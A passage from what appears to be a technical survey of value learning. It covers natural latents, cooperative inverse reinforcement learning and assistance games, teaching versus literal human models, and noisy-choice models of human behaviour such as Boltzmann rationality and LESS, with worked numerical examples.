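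If ghosts don't exist, no plan can make them happier or sadder, so the agent could reasonably give every plan the same score for their happiness and choose on other grounds. The problem is harder when a false belief supports much of what a person values. For example, someone who believes they owe honesty and generosity to the spirits of their ancestors might not want an AI to discard those duties because the spirits don't exist.

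A more hopeful reply is that different minds mostly end up with the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concepts, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. They also prove when such a match is certain. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them by a hidden variable, so that given the variable's value, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, exactly when hers can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

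The proof has two steps. First, Alice's hidden variable must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, because Bob might use either one as his hidden variable. Second, Bob's variable must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes the value of Alice's variable. Temperature is an example. You can determine it from any large portion of a gas at equilibrium, and once you know it, the detailed state of one portion gives you no information about a distant one.

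If we put a person in Alice's place and an AI in Bob's, the theorem guarantees that the AI's variables determine the person's concept of temperature. Happiness may not work this way, since a smile can hide misery. Wentworth and Lorell note that a variable with these properties doesn't always exist. Their theorem also requires that both parties make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but people want a capable AI partly because it predicts things better than they do. Even if the AI's model contained a perfect counterpart of the person's concept, the designer would still have to make the AI's goal refer to it.

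A reviewer writing under *The Pointers Problem* thinks that the puzzle arises partly from treating a person's model as fixed. People learn, so they are better described as having a loose basic picture of the world and many detailed hypotheses that would fill it in. If each hypothesis comes with a map back to the basic picture, and utility depends only on that picture, then a person's values are defined whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. This resembles de Blanc's translation, except that the maps exist from the start.

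The reviewer agrees with Demski that the AI should adopt the person's prior as well as their utility function, so that the person would consider it rational to run the AI. The AI could still do better than the person with better sensors and more computing power. But it couldn't consider any discovery that didn't fit the person's basic picture of the world, and its designer would have to learn that picture and the person's prior, as well as what the person wants.

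## Assistance games, in which only the human knows the shared reward

In an assistance game, the person is a second player, who knows that the agent is trying to learn from them and can act in ways that make this easier. Dewey's and Hibbard's agents also learn about people from evidence, but the people don't choose that evidence with the agent in mind.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as an improvement on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that watched a person in the morning could infer a desire for coffee and adopt it, and would then want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead. A harder problem is that the standard method assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, which is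 a poor way to teach it. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it practise, even if its first attempts fail.

### The rules

The game has one human and one robot. The designer specifies:

- a set of world states, s;
- a set of actions for the human, a_H, and another for the robot, a_R;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
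- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ);
- a prior distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Chance draws the first state and θ from the prior. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it cannot simply read θ off the rewards. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total,

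E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ]

Since the reward is shared, the human gains whenever the robot understands θ better. The designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as separate goals.

In the common template's terms, Θ supplies the candidate utility functions and the prior gives their probabilities. But the list contains no likelihood, because none of its items describes how a person with a given θ behaves.

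### From two players to one planner

Cooperative games in which the players know different things are usually very hard to solve, since each player may have to reason about everything the other might have seen. General methods take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because the reward parameter θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't.

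An imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ can turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "chop tomatoes if you want soup, and spinach if you want salad". The human applies the rule to their own θ and acts. Because the coordinator makes all the decisions but can't see the full state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Each hidden state is a pair of a world state and a θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

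When the human chops a tomato, the coordinator knows which rule the human was following, so it can update the probabilities of soup and salad. What happens next depends only on the current state, θ and later actions, so the past matters only as evidence about θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot responds only to the current state and its belief about θ, and the human responds only to these and θ itself.

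The single-agent problem can still be very large, because the coordinator has to choose among all possible rules. Three human actions and six possible recipes give 3⁶ = 729 rules, and with three robot actions the coordinator has 2,187 options at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid most of this work. A plan for the robot already states how it will respond to each human action. Since the human knows θ, the planner can calculate the human's best action for each recipe and ignore all other rules, which leaves only the robot's three actions to compare.

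In a cooking task with three recipes, the new method cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the task with six in about 0.3 seconds.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theory with a game in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

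The robot's decision is simpler because it will get no more evidence. It therefore behaves like the agent with a fixed blend of utility functions, and because reward is linear in θ, it needs only the average θ under its beliefs. If that average is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50 whatever m is. The mixed batch is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

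Suppose first that the human is what the paper calls an expert demonstrator, who maximizes the reward from their own turn. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) and one of each is worth 1, so this person makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, and makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects such a person and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average over that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples.

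For a person with θ = 0.49, who likes the two products almost equally, this is a poor result:

| The human makes | Value now | The robot makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on their own turn, the person gains 4.10 on the robot's.

The same comparison gives the point at which a person should switch. Making one of each always leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Making two staples leads to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). The two are equal when

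51 = 92(1 − θ), or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the human should switch to making two paperclips at θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these values the human should make one of each. A robot that expects this will still respond the same way, because its average estimate of θ is 0.5 after seeing one of each and about 0.22 after seeing two staples. Neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

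The lower threshold is slightly above 4/9, the value of θ at which the robot's mixed batch becomes better than 90 staples, because the human gives up some reward by signaling for the mixed batch. At θ = 0.445, the mixed batch would be worth 0.05 more than the staples, but the human would lose 0.11 by signaling for it.

Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because just 11% of people fall in the middle band. But the example proves that a person may do better by not behaving like an expert, even when the robot expects one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers who assume expert demonstrations should expect experienced users to violate that assumption.

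### Teaching a robot to navigate and cook

Another experiment tested teaching in a larger task, with simulated people. On a grid map, the human steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random place and moved by itself, using the reward function it had inferred. The reward at each location depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map. For each number of features, the experiment used 500 randomly drawn reward functions and compared an expert demonstration with a teaching demonstration of each function.

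In the paper's illustrated example, the expert went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. The teacher visited both areas of high reward. Over the whole experiment, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot estimated the reward function more accurately when it learned from the teacher than when it learned from the expert. It also had lower regret, which is the reward it lost by not knowing the true function.

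The robot's inference method has a setting for how reliably it expects the human to take the best route, and regret was lowest when this was moderate. A robot that expects random movement learns nothing from the route. If it expects the human always to take the best route, many reward functions would produce the same route, so the human can't show which of them is true. A robot that expects some mistakes can learn from a route that is slightly worse than the best one but much more typical of one reward function than of the others.

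In a cooking task studied by Malik and colleagues, the human can teach the robot by doing nothing. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins with the meat. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup starts on the tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. This wastes a turn, but adding bread might confuse the robot because both recipes use it. On tasks of this kind, the optimal pair always made the right dish. When the human ignored the robot's need to learn, and the robot expected this, the pair failed up to half the time.

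### The policy that the robot assumes

To read a wasted turn as a request for a sandwich, the robot needs a likelihood after all. Its update is

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, θ) · b(θ)

where b is the robot's belief before the human acts, b′ is its belief afterwards, and π_H is the probability that a human with parameter θ takes action a_H. This policy, π_H, is the link in an assistance game. In Dewey's design, somebody had to write P(Uᵢ | h\*) by hand. Here, solving the game produces π_H as well as the robot's own policy, so the designer seems to get the link for free.

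The solution to an assistance game includes a policy for the human, π_H, and assumes that the human follows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best that the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ, and they call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players in this way. A designer can program the robot to follow its policy but can't make the human follow π_H.

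Coordination can fail even if both players are perfectly rational. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) imagine a human with a red button and a blue button, and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Each button could stand for the object of its own colour or of the other colour, and either code works if both players use it. The rewards don't favour either code, so rational players could choose different ones. People tend to choose whichever seems more natural, but a designer would have to add that tendency to the model of the human.

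Their own kitchen example shows that a robot can learn little from an action unless it and the human share a code for interpreting it. The human wants either soup or salad, and the robot infers soup when the human waits instead of adding spinach. In the kitchen example from Malik and colleagues, waiting meant that the human wanted the dish that wasn't soup.

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a related game in which the human is still learning which of several options is best, and the robot chooses which one to try based on the human's actions. If the human treats these actions purely as messages, the pair can learn as well as possible. But if the robot decodes the messages differently from how the human encodes them, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

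Fisac and colleagues modeled an imperfect human, who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with an adjustable amount of noise. With four recipes and fairly little noise, the human and robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time when the human taught and the robot expected teaching, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's need to learn and the robot expected that. With a lot of noise, the figures were 29% and 24%. These results are calculated, assuming that the human behaves exactly as the robot expects.

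Malik and colleagues' method accepts any human policy that depends on how good each action is, but the designer has to supply that policy. They trained robots to expect teaching, under various assumptions about noise, then paired them with humans who taught and humans who didn't. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time with humans who taught. With humans who didn't, they succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was otherwise rational and about 40% if not.

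### Literal people and teaching people

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a simple building task to show what is lost by making each assumption about people. The task starts with two blocks, one on top of the other. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one. The human wants one of two shapes. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

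A literal person does what the task requires without considering what the robot will infer. If they want the wide shape, they must place their block at the side. If they want the tall one, both placements are equally good, so they choose each half the time. Suppose a literal robot, which expects such a person, starts with probability b for the wide shape. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

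P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the result is only 1/3, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If the human puts a block on top instead, that move itself spoils the wide shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants the wide shape has no move that will get it. Greater rationality wouldn't help, because the human in this calculation is already perfectly rational.

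A person who is teaching (called "pedagogic" in the literature) considers how the robot will react. If they want the tall shape, they put their block on top, which only makes sense for that shape. A block at the side therefore means they want the wide shape. A robot that expects teaching (called "pragmatic") becomes certain of the shape after one move, whatever its prior was.

With b = 0.2, the four possible pairings would get the right shape this often:

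| Person | Robot | Wide shape wanted | Tall shape wanted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaching | pragmatic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| teaching | literal | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| literal | literal | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| literal | pragmatic | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot does best with a person who knows the signalling convention and worst with one who doesn't. For example, a literal person who wants the tall shape puts the block at the side half the time, and the robot then confidently builds the wrong shape.

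Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this order holds in every game with a shared reward. Write U for the payoff, H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the teaching human and pragmatic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so switching to R₀ can't help. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀, because the teaching human has adapted to the literal robot. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so switching to R₁ can't help. So a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as one that treats a human who isn't teaching as a teacher.

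They then tested the robots on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from sixty people. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours either was safe or took away 2 points. Some participants played only for their own points. The others knew that another person would learn from watching them, and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score. The robots had to work out from the recorded moves which colours were safe.

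As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with participants who were trying to teach. But even with participants who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly so. In simulations where people taught exactly as modeled, the pragmatic robot had been clearly better.

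One reason is that some of the teachers weren't teaching much. The literal model described 30% of them better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. That was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

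Milli and Dragan found that a blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either did alone, but using it in the pragmatic robot did not make the robot's inferences more accurate. They also constructed a small example in which the model that predicts people's actions better is worse for inferring their goals. In this example, people with either of two goals sometimes take the same action. The better predictor gives that action equal probability under both goals, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it. The worse predictor exaggerates how often people with the second goal take it, which pushes the robot towards the right answer.

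However, that example depends on a second mistake. The robot's prior treats the two goals as equally common, but the second goal is twice as common in the data. The exaggeration helped only because it cancelled this error. With the correct prior, the better predictor would do just as well as the other one.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The building task partly supports this, since a person who knows the code can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot once its prior for that shape is low enough. The paper calls a robot corrigible if the person can steer it to any goal from any starting belief, which is narrower than accepting being switched off. People who don't know the code would have to discover it, and until then they would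 get a wide shape half the time when they wanted a tall one.

The paper also identifies a class of games that need only one round of this reasoning. The round starts with the literal human, then derives the literal robot's response, the teaching human's response to that robot, and the pragmatic robot's response to that human. If each goal then has its own distinguishing actions, and the human loses no reward by taking them, the teaching human's and pragmatic robot's policies are an optimal pair for the whole game. The robot learns the goal in a single step, and finding the policies takes about as much computation as it would if the robot already knew the goal. The paperclip game falls outside this class because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to send the signal.

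Even in the building task, the code depends on assuming that the person expects the robot to make occasional mistakes. If the literal robot always made its best move, a person who wanted the tall shape would get it from either placement and have no reason to prefer the top. At the noise level used in the paper's main examples, b = 0.2, the top placement is worth 1.76 to this person and the side placement 1.32. This gap shrinks exponentially as the expected mistakes become rarer, and a real person might not notice it. The designer's model of the human therefore includes a guess about how reliable people think robots are.

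### Learning to play together

The methods so far work out both policies before play begins. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies whether the two players could instead develop a good code by playing many times. In each of T rounds, the human sees that round's preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Their performance is compared with that of the pair of fixed policies that would have earned the most over all the rounds.

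Trying every pair of human and assistant policies is impractical. With ten preferences, four human actions and five assistant actions, there are 4¹⁰ × 5⁴ pairs, or about 655 million. The algorithms avoid this search by treating the assistant's policy as a list with one response for each human action, from which a human with a given preference can pick whichever entry suits them best. Each new entry tends to add less than the one before, because it may serve preferences that the list already covers. For problems with such diminishing returns, efficient methods can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

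In the repeated game, the human uses such a method to plan for both players and carries out the human's half. The assistant learns separately, for each human action, which response earns the most. The human must change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Over time the pair's average reward reaches at least 63% of the best pair's, apart from a shortfall that shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/4, where T is the number of rounds. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, or only about four times as many if the players agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of plan.

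No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof uses games in which the human's actions serve only as signals. If there are k signals, the assistant can use at most k different responses, and each response satisfies some of the possible preferences. Choosing the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum is NP-hard. This limit applies to the worst case, so many games may be much easier.

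The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play starts. If the preferences could depend on the players' earlier choices, then in some games the pair would fall short by a constant amount per round, however long they played.

This assistant needs no model of the human, only knowledge of its own possible actions and the reward it receives after each one. In the original game, the robot could not use the rewards as evidence and had to infer θ from what the human did. Here, the designer has to supply a channel that reports after every round how well the person's wishes were met, and the person has to follow the prescribed algorithm. The assistant is close to the reinforcement learner in Dewey's first rule, so its usefulness depends on whether the reported reward tracks what the person wants.

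## Noisy-choice models of how people act on what they want

Someone who prefers coffee will still order tea now and then. A machine that learns from people's choices therefore needs a rule for how often they pick something other than what they like best. Most designers use Boltzmann rationality, which gives each option c in a set C the probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the value of option c to the person, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks good options. If there are two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, the person chooses at random at β = 0, picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1, since e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and picks it 95% of the time at β = 3. The reliability setting in the navigation experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues was a parameter of this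 kind.

### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice probabilities. Take a menu A and a smaller menu B that is part of it. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states the axiom, every option a in B satisfies

p(a, A) = p(a, B) · p(B, A)

The chance of choosing a from the full menu is the chance that the choice falls in B, a smaller menu containing a, times the chance of choosing a from B alone. If no option has a probability of zero, this is equivalent to saying that the odds of choosing a over b are the same whatever else is on the menu. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

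The rest takes a few lines. Pick any option o as a yardstick, and let v(a) be the odds of a against o when they are the only two options. These odds hold on every menu that contains both, so p(a, A) = v(a) · p(o, A). The probabilities on a menu sum to one, which gives

p(a, A) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

If o isn't on the menu, we can add it without changing the odds among the other options. Each v(a) is positive, so we can write it as an exponential.

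Boltzmann rationality needs a further assumption, because the axiom doesn't mention reward. A person whose weights v(a) were the rewards themselves would also obey the axiom, and would choose an option worth 2 over one worth 1 two-thirds of the time. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) lists the missing assumption separately: the weight is an exponential function of the reward.

The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula in 1974 from a different starting point. His chooser always takes the option that seems best, but how good an option seems is its true reward plus random noise. The noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. If the noise has scale 1/β, the probability that option c seems worth less than t is

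exp(−w_c · e^(−βt)), where w_c = exp(β · r(c))

Multiplying these probabilities for all the options gives the same expression with W, the sum of all the weights, in place of w_c. To find how often c seems best, we add up, over every value of t, the chance that c seems worth t and everything else seems worth less:

∫ β · w_c · e^(−βt) · exp(−W · e^(−βt)) dt = w_c / W

This is the Boltzmann formula again, where β is now the inverse of the size of the noise in the person's judgement.

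A third derivation, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), assumes only that we know the person's average reward. Suppose the options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the person averages 1.5. They could reach that average by alternating between the top two options, but the distribution that adds the least further information (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution with β ≈ 0.83, which gives the options probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* presents this as a model of Herbert Simon's "satisficer", who accepts anything good enough. The match is loose, because a satisficer who insists on at least 1 would never take the option worth 0, while the formula gives that option a probability of 11.6%.

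### From routes to reward functions

Since the formula is a likelihood, a machine can put it straight into Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), did this for people who act over many steps. A single step may earn nothing by itself, so they score it by Q\*, the total reward the person can expect if they take that step and then act optimally:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β · Q\*(s, a; R))

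They assume that the person is trying to maximize reward, isn't experimenting, and doesn't change their way of acting over time. The machine can then multiply the likelihoods of all the steps it has seen and end up with a probability for every candidate reward function. They prove that the machine can choose its own policy by averaging the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities, and maximizing the average, which is the fixed blend from the common template.

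Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the formula to whole paths instead:

P(path | θ) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

where f lists features of the path, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and θ gives each feature a weight. The machine adjusts θ until the feature totals it predicts match the ones it observed.

The two versions can give the same path different probabilities. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The path version assigns each path a probability of one third. The step version splits the probability at the first junction, so the separate path gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The step version gives different figures for the return trip from B to A because the junctions come in a different order. Ziebart and colleagues compared the versions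 on trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The most likely route under the path version shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 77.3% for the step version and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

### Corrections, commands and silence

People also reveal what they want by grabbing a robot's arm or telling it to keep off the rug. A reward function scores the robot's behaviour, so it cannot score these acts directly. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat each act as a choice from a set of options and map every option to robot behaviour. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where r is the reward function and ψ is the mapping.

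| What the person does | Assumed options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| compares two behaviours | the two behaviours | itself |
| pushes the robot's arm | every possible push | the planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| gives a command | every command they might have given | any behaviour that fits the command, all equally likely |
| presses the off switch | pressing it or not | staying still, or carrying on |

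The first row is the two-option case, which developers of language models use under the name of the Bradley–Terry model.

The options a person passed over can tell us as much about what they want as the one they chose. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and a robot that considers the other commands the person could have given can infer that they probably want something else.

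Nobody observes these sets of options, though, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get them wrong. Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than stopping, and β = 1. If the user could have stopped the robot and didn't, the probability that the plan is good rises to 0.73. If the robot counts ten minutes of silence as ten such choices, the odds that the plan is good rise to about 22,000 to 1. But if the user was in another room the whole time, their only option was to do nothing, so their silence was no evidence about the plan.

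### Caring a lot or choosing carefully

In every version of the formula, β and reward appear only as a product. A person with β = 1 who values coffee at 3 and tea at 0 orders coffee 95% of the time, and so does a person with β = 3 who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0. The first cares more about the drink and the second chooses more carefully, but an observer couldn't tell them apart from any number of drink orders. Adding the same amount to every option's reward also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Ziebart and colleagues leave out β, so a large θ in their model can mean strong preferences or careful driving.

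This may do no harm when a machine serves one person, because the best option is the same at every scale. It matters when the machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, or against a cost measured in other units.

Designers can remove the ambiguity by fixing the scale of the candidates in advance, but then β determines how fast the machine becomes confident. In the office assistant example, suppose each candidate utility function assigns 1 to the preferred drink and 0 to the other, and the user orders coffee seven times out of ten. The odds that the user prefers coffee are then about 55 to 1 with β = 1, and about 163,000 to 1 with β = 3. Different kinds of feedback can also have different values of β. If the machine sees the same preference expressed in both comparisons and corrections, it can learn the ratio between their two values of β, but the overall scale remains a convention.

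### The red bus and the blue bus

A commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, so the formula gives each a probability of a half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. The commuter likes all three options equally, so each now gets a third, and the predicted chance of going by bus rises from a half to two-thirds. A more sensible prediction would leave the car at a half and give each bus a quarter. According to *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026), the economist Gerard Debreu made this kind of objection as early as 1960, in a review of Luce's work.

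In McFadden's derivation, the extra third arises because each bus gets independent noise, which gives buses two chances to seem better than the car. In reality, whatever makes a commuter prefer the bus on a particular morning probably applies to both colours.

Mistaken predictions of this kind also distort what a machine learns. Suppose β = 1 and the machine gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the commuter is indifferent or that she values the car 1 more than any bus. A trip by car raises the probability of the second hypothesis to 0.59 if there is one bus, but to 0.73 if there are a hundred buses in different colours. If the second hypothesis is instead that she values every bus 1 more than the car, a trip by bus raises its probability to 0.59 with one bus, but to just 0.502 with a hundred. Bobu and colleagues call these errors over-learning and under-learning. They are hard to avoid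 in robotics, where a robot arm can reach a cup by endlessly many paths that are nearly the same.

An experiment tested the prediction on people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw two more good paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

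Their own model, LESS, divides each option's weight by the amount of company it has:

P(c) ∝ exp(r(c)) / Σ s(c, c′)

where s(c, c′) is large when c and c′ are similar. Two identical buses halve each other's weight, which gives the sensible answer above. For the grid, LESS predicted that 47.5% would still go left. The 41% is closer to this than to 23%, though a group of 37 is too small to show whether the extra paths drew a few people away.

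With LESS, the designer has to decide what makes two options similar. Red and blue buses are interchangeable to a commuter but perhaps not to a four-year-old. LESS also had mixed results with real demonstrations, in which twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. When the robot learned from one demonstration at a time, its conclusions in two of the three tasks depended less on which alternative paths it happened to consider than they did under the Boltzmann formula. When it pooled all twelve demonstrations, its conclusions depended more on those paths than under the Boltzmann formula.

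### Slips, habits and temptations

Boltzmann rationality also assumes that mistakes are independent of each other and that large ones are exponentially rarer than small ones. Researchers have alternatives for cases where this seems wrong, but each requires more from the designer.

| Model | What it assumes about the person | What the designer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| ε-noise | picks the best option, apart from occasional random slips | how often people slip |
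| LESS | chooses as in the Boltzmann formula, but similar options share their probability | a measure of similarity |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | settles on a whole way of acting, usually a good one, and keeps to it | how likely each way of acting is before reward counts |
| false belief and time-inconsistency | plans from beliefs that may be false, and may give in to temptation | the possible beliefs and the form of the temptation |
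| a person still learning | chooses better with experience | how their learning proceeds |

Under ε-noise, a person takes the best option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from the whole menu. For example, suppose a robot sees a woman fall into a pond. Beforehand, it was 99.9% sure that she would find this 10 points worse than staying on the path, with a 0.1% chance that she doesn't mind ponds. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 makes a 10-point mistake so improbable that the robot is now 92% sure she doesn't mind. With ε = 0.1, it is only 1% sure, because ε-noise makes large mistakes as likely as small ones. But since the probabilities under ε-noise depend only on which option is best, the robot can't learn from choices how much better that option is.

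The Boltzmann formula treats repeated mistakes as separate accidents. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the commuter is known to want the shortest walk, the formula still predicts route B for the fifth day. If the commuter's goal is unknown, a machine using the formula will infer that they prefer route A. Suppose A is equally likely to be 1 better or 1 worse than B, and β = 1. The four trips then raise the probability that A is better from 50% to 98%.

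Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Once someone has taken route A a few times, the machine expects them to keep taking it. The trips also become weaker evidence of a preference. If the commuter chose the habit once, with the odds that the old formula gives to a single trip, the machine is only 73% sure that A is better, however many mornings it watches.

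Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players make soup together. Even when given the reward, the Boltzmann formula predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on a large amount of human play, and it adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan expect it to improve reward inference too, but left that to future work. There is reason for caution, because predicting people's moves better did not make the inferences of Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot more accurate. Laidlaw and Dragan's model also treats each person's habit as an independent draw, so if a misleading sign sends a thousand commuters down route A, the machine will again infer that people like that route.

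A model of human choice should represent the causes of errors that many people share. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's next cigarette perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

The simulated people divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice, who doesn't foresee her own impatience, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has the same tastes but foresees her impatience, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

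In one test, the data showed a person eating doughnuts on two trips out of three and taking a long route to the café on the other. A model that leaves out impatience infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues, which includes impatience, gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise. Only 54% of fifty people who saw the same trips agreed, and Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than other people's guesses. False beliefs add still more possible explanations. Someone who takes Beth's route past a closed noodle shop may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

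The café answer also depends on a design decision that no observation of Alice could settle. The model's designer defines her preference as the value she would give each meal without the discount for delay, so the doughnut counts as a lapse. Another designer could count what she wants at the shop door as an equally real preference.

A simpler approach keeps the Boltzmann formula and varies β. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β depend on the person's situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias affected each comparison, then lowers β where that probability is high. Models trained this way chose unbiased answers more often than models trained with a fixed β. But as long as β is above zero, a biased choice still counts as evidence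 for the option the person chose. If three out of four raters fall for the same fallacy on the same question, the machine will learn the fallacy unless it gives each of their ratings less than a third of the weight it gives the fourth rater's.

### People who don't yet know what they like

All of these models except the last in the table assume that the person already knows how good the options are. But a subscriber to a film service may have to watch a few westerns to find out whether they like them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a machine can infer from such a person's choices if it can't see how much they enjoyed each film.

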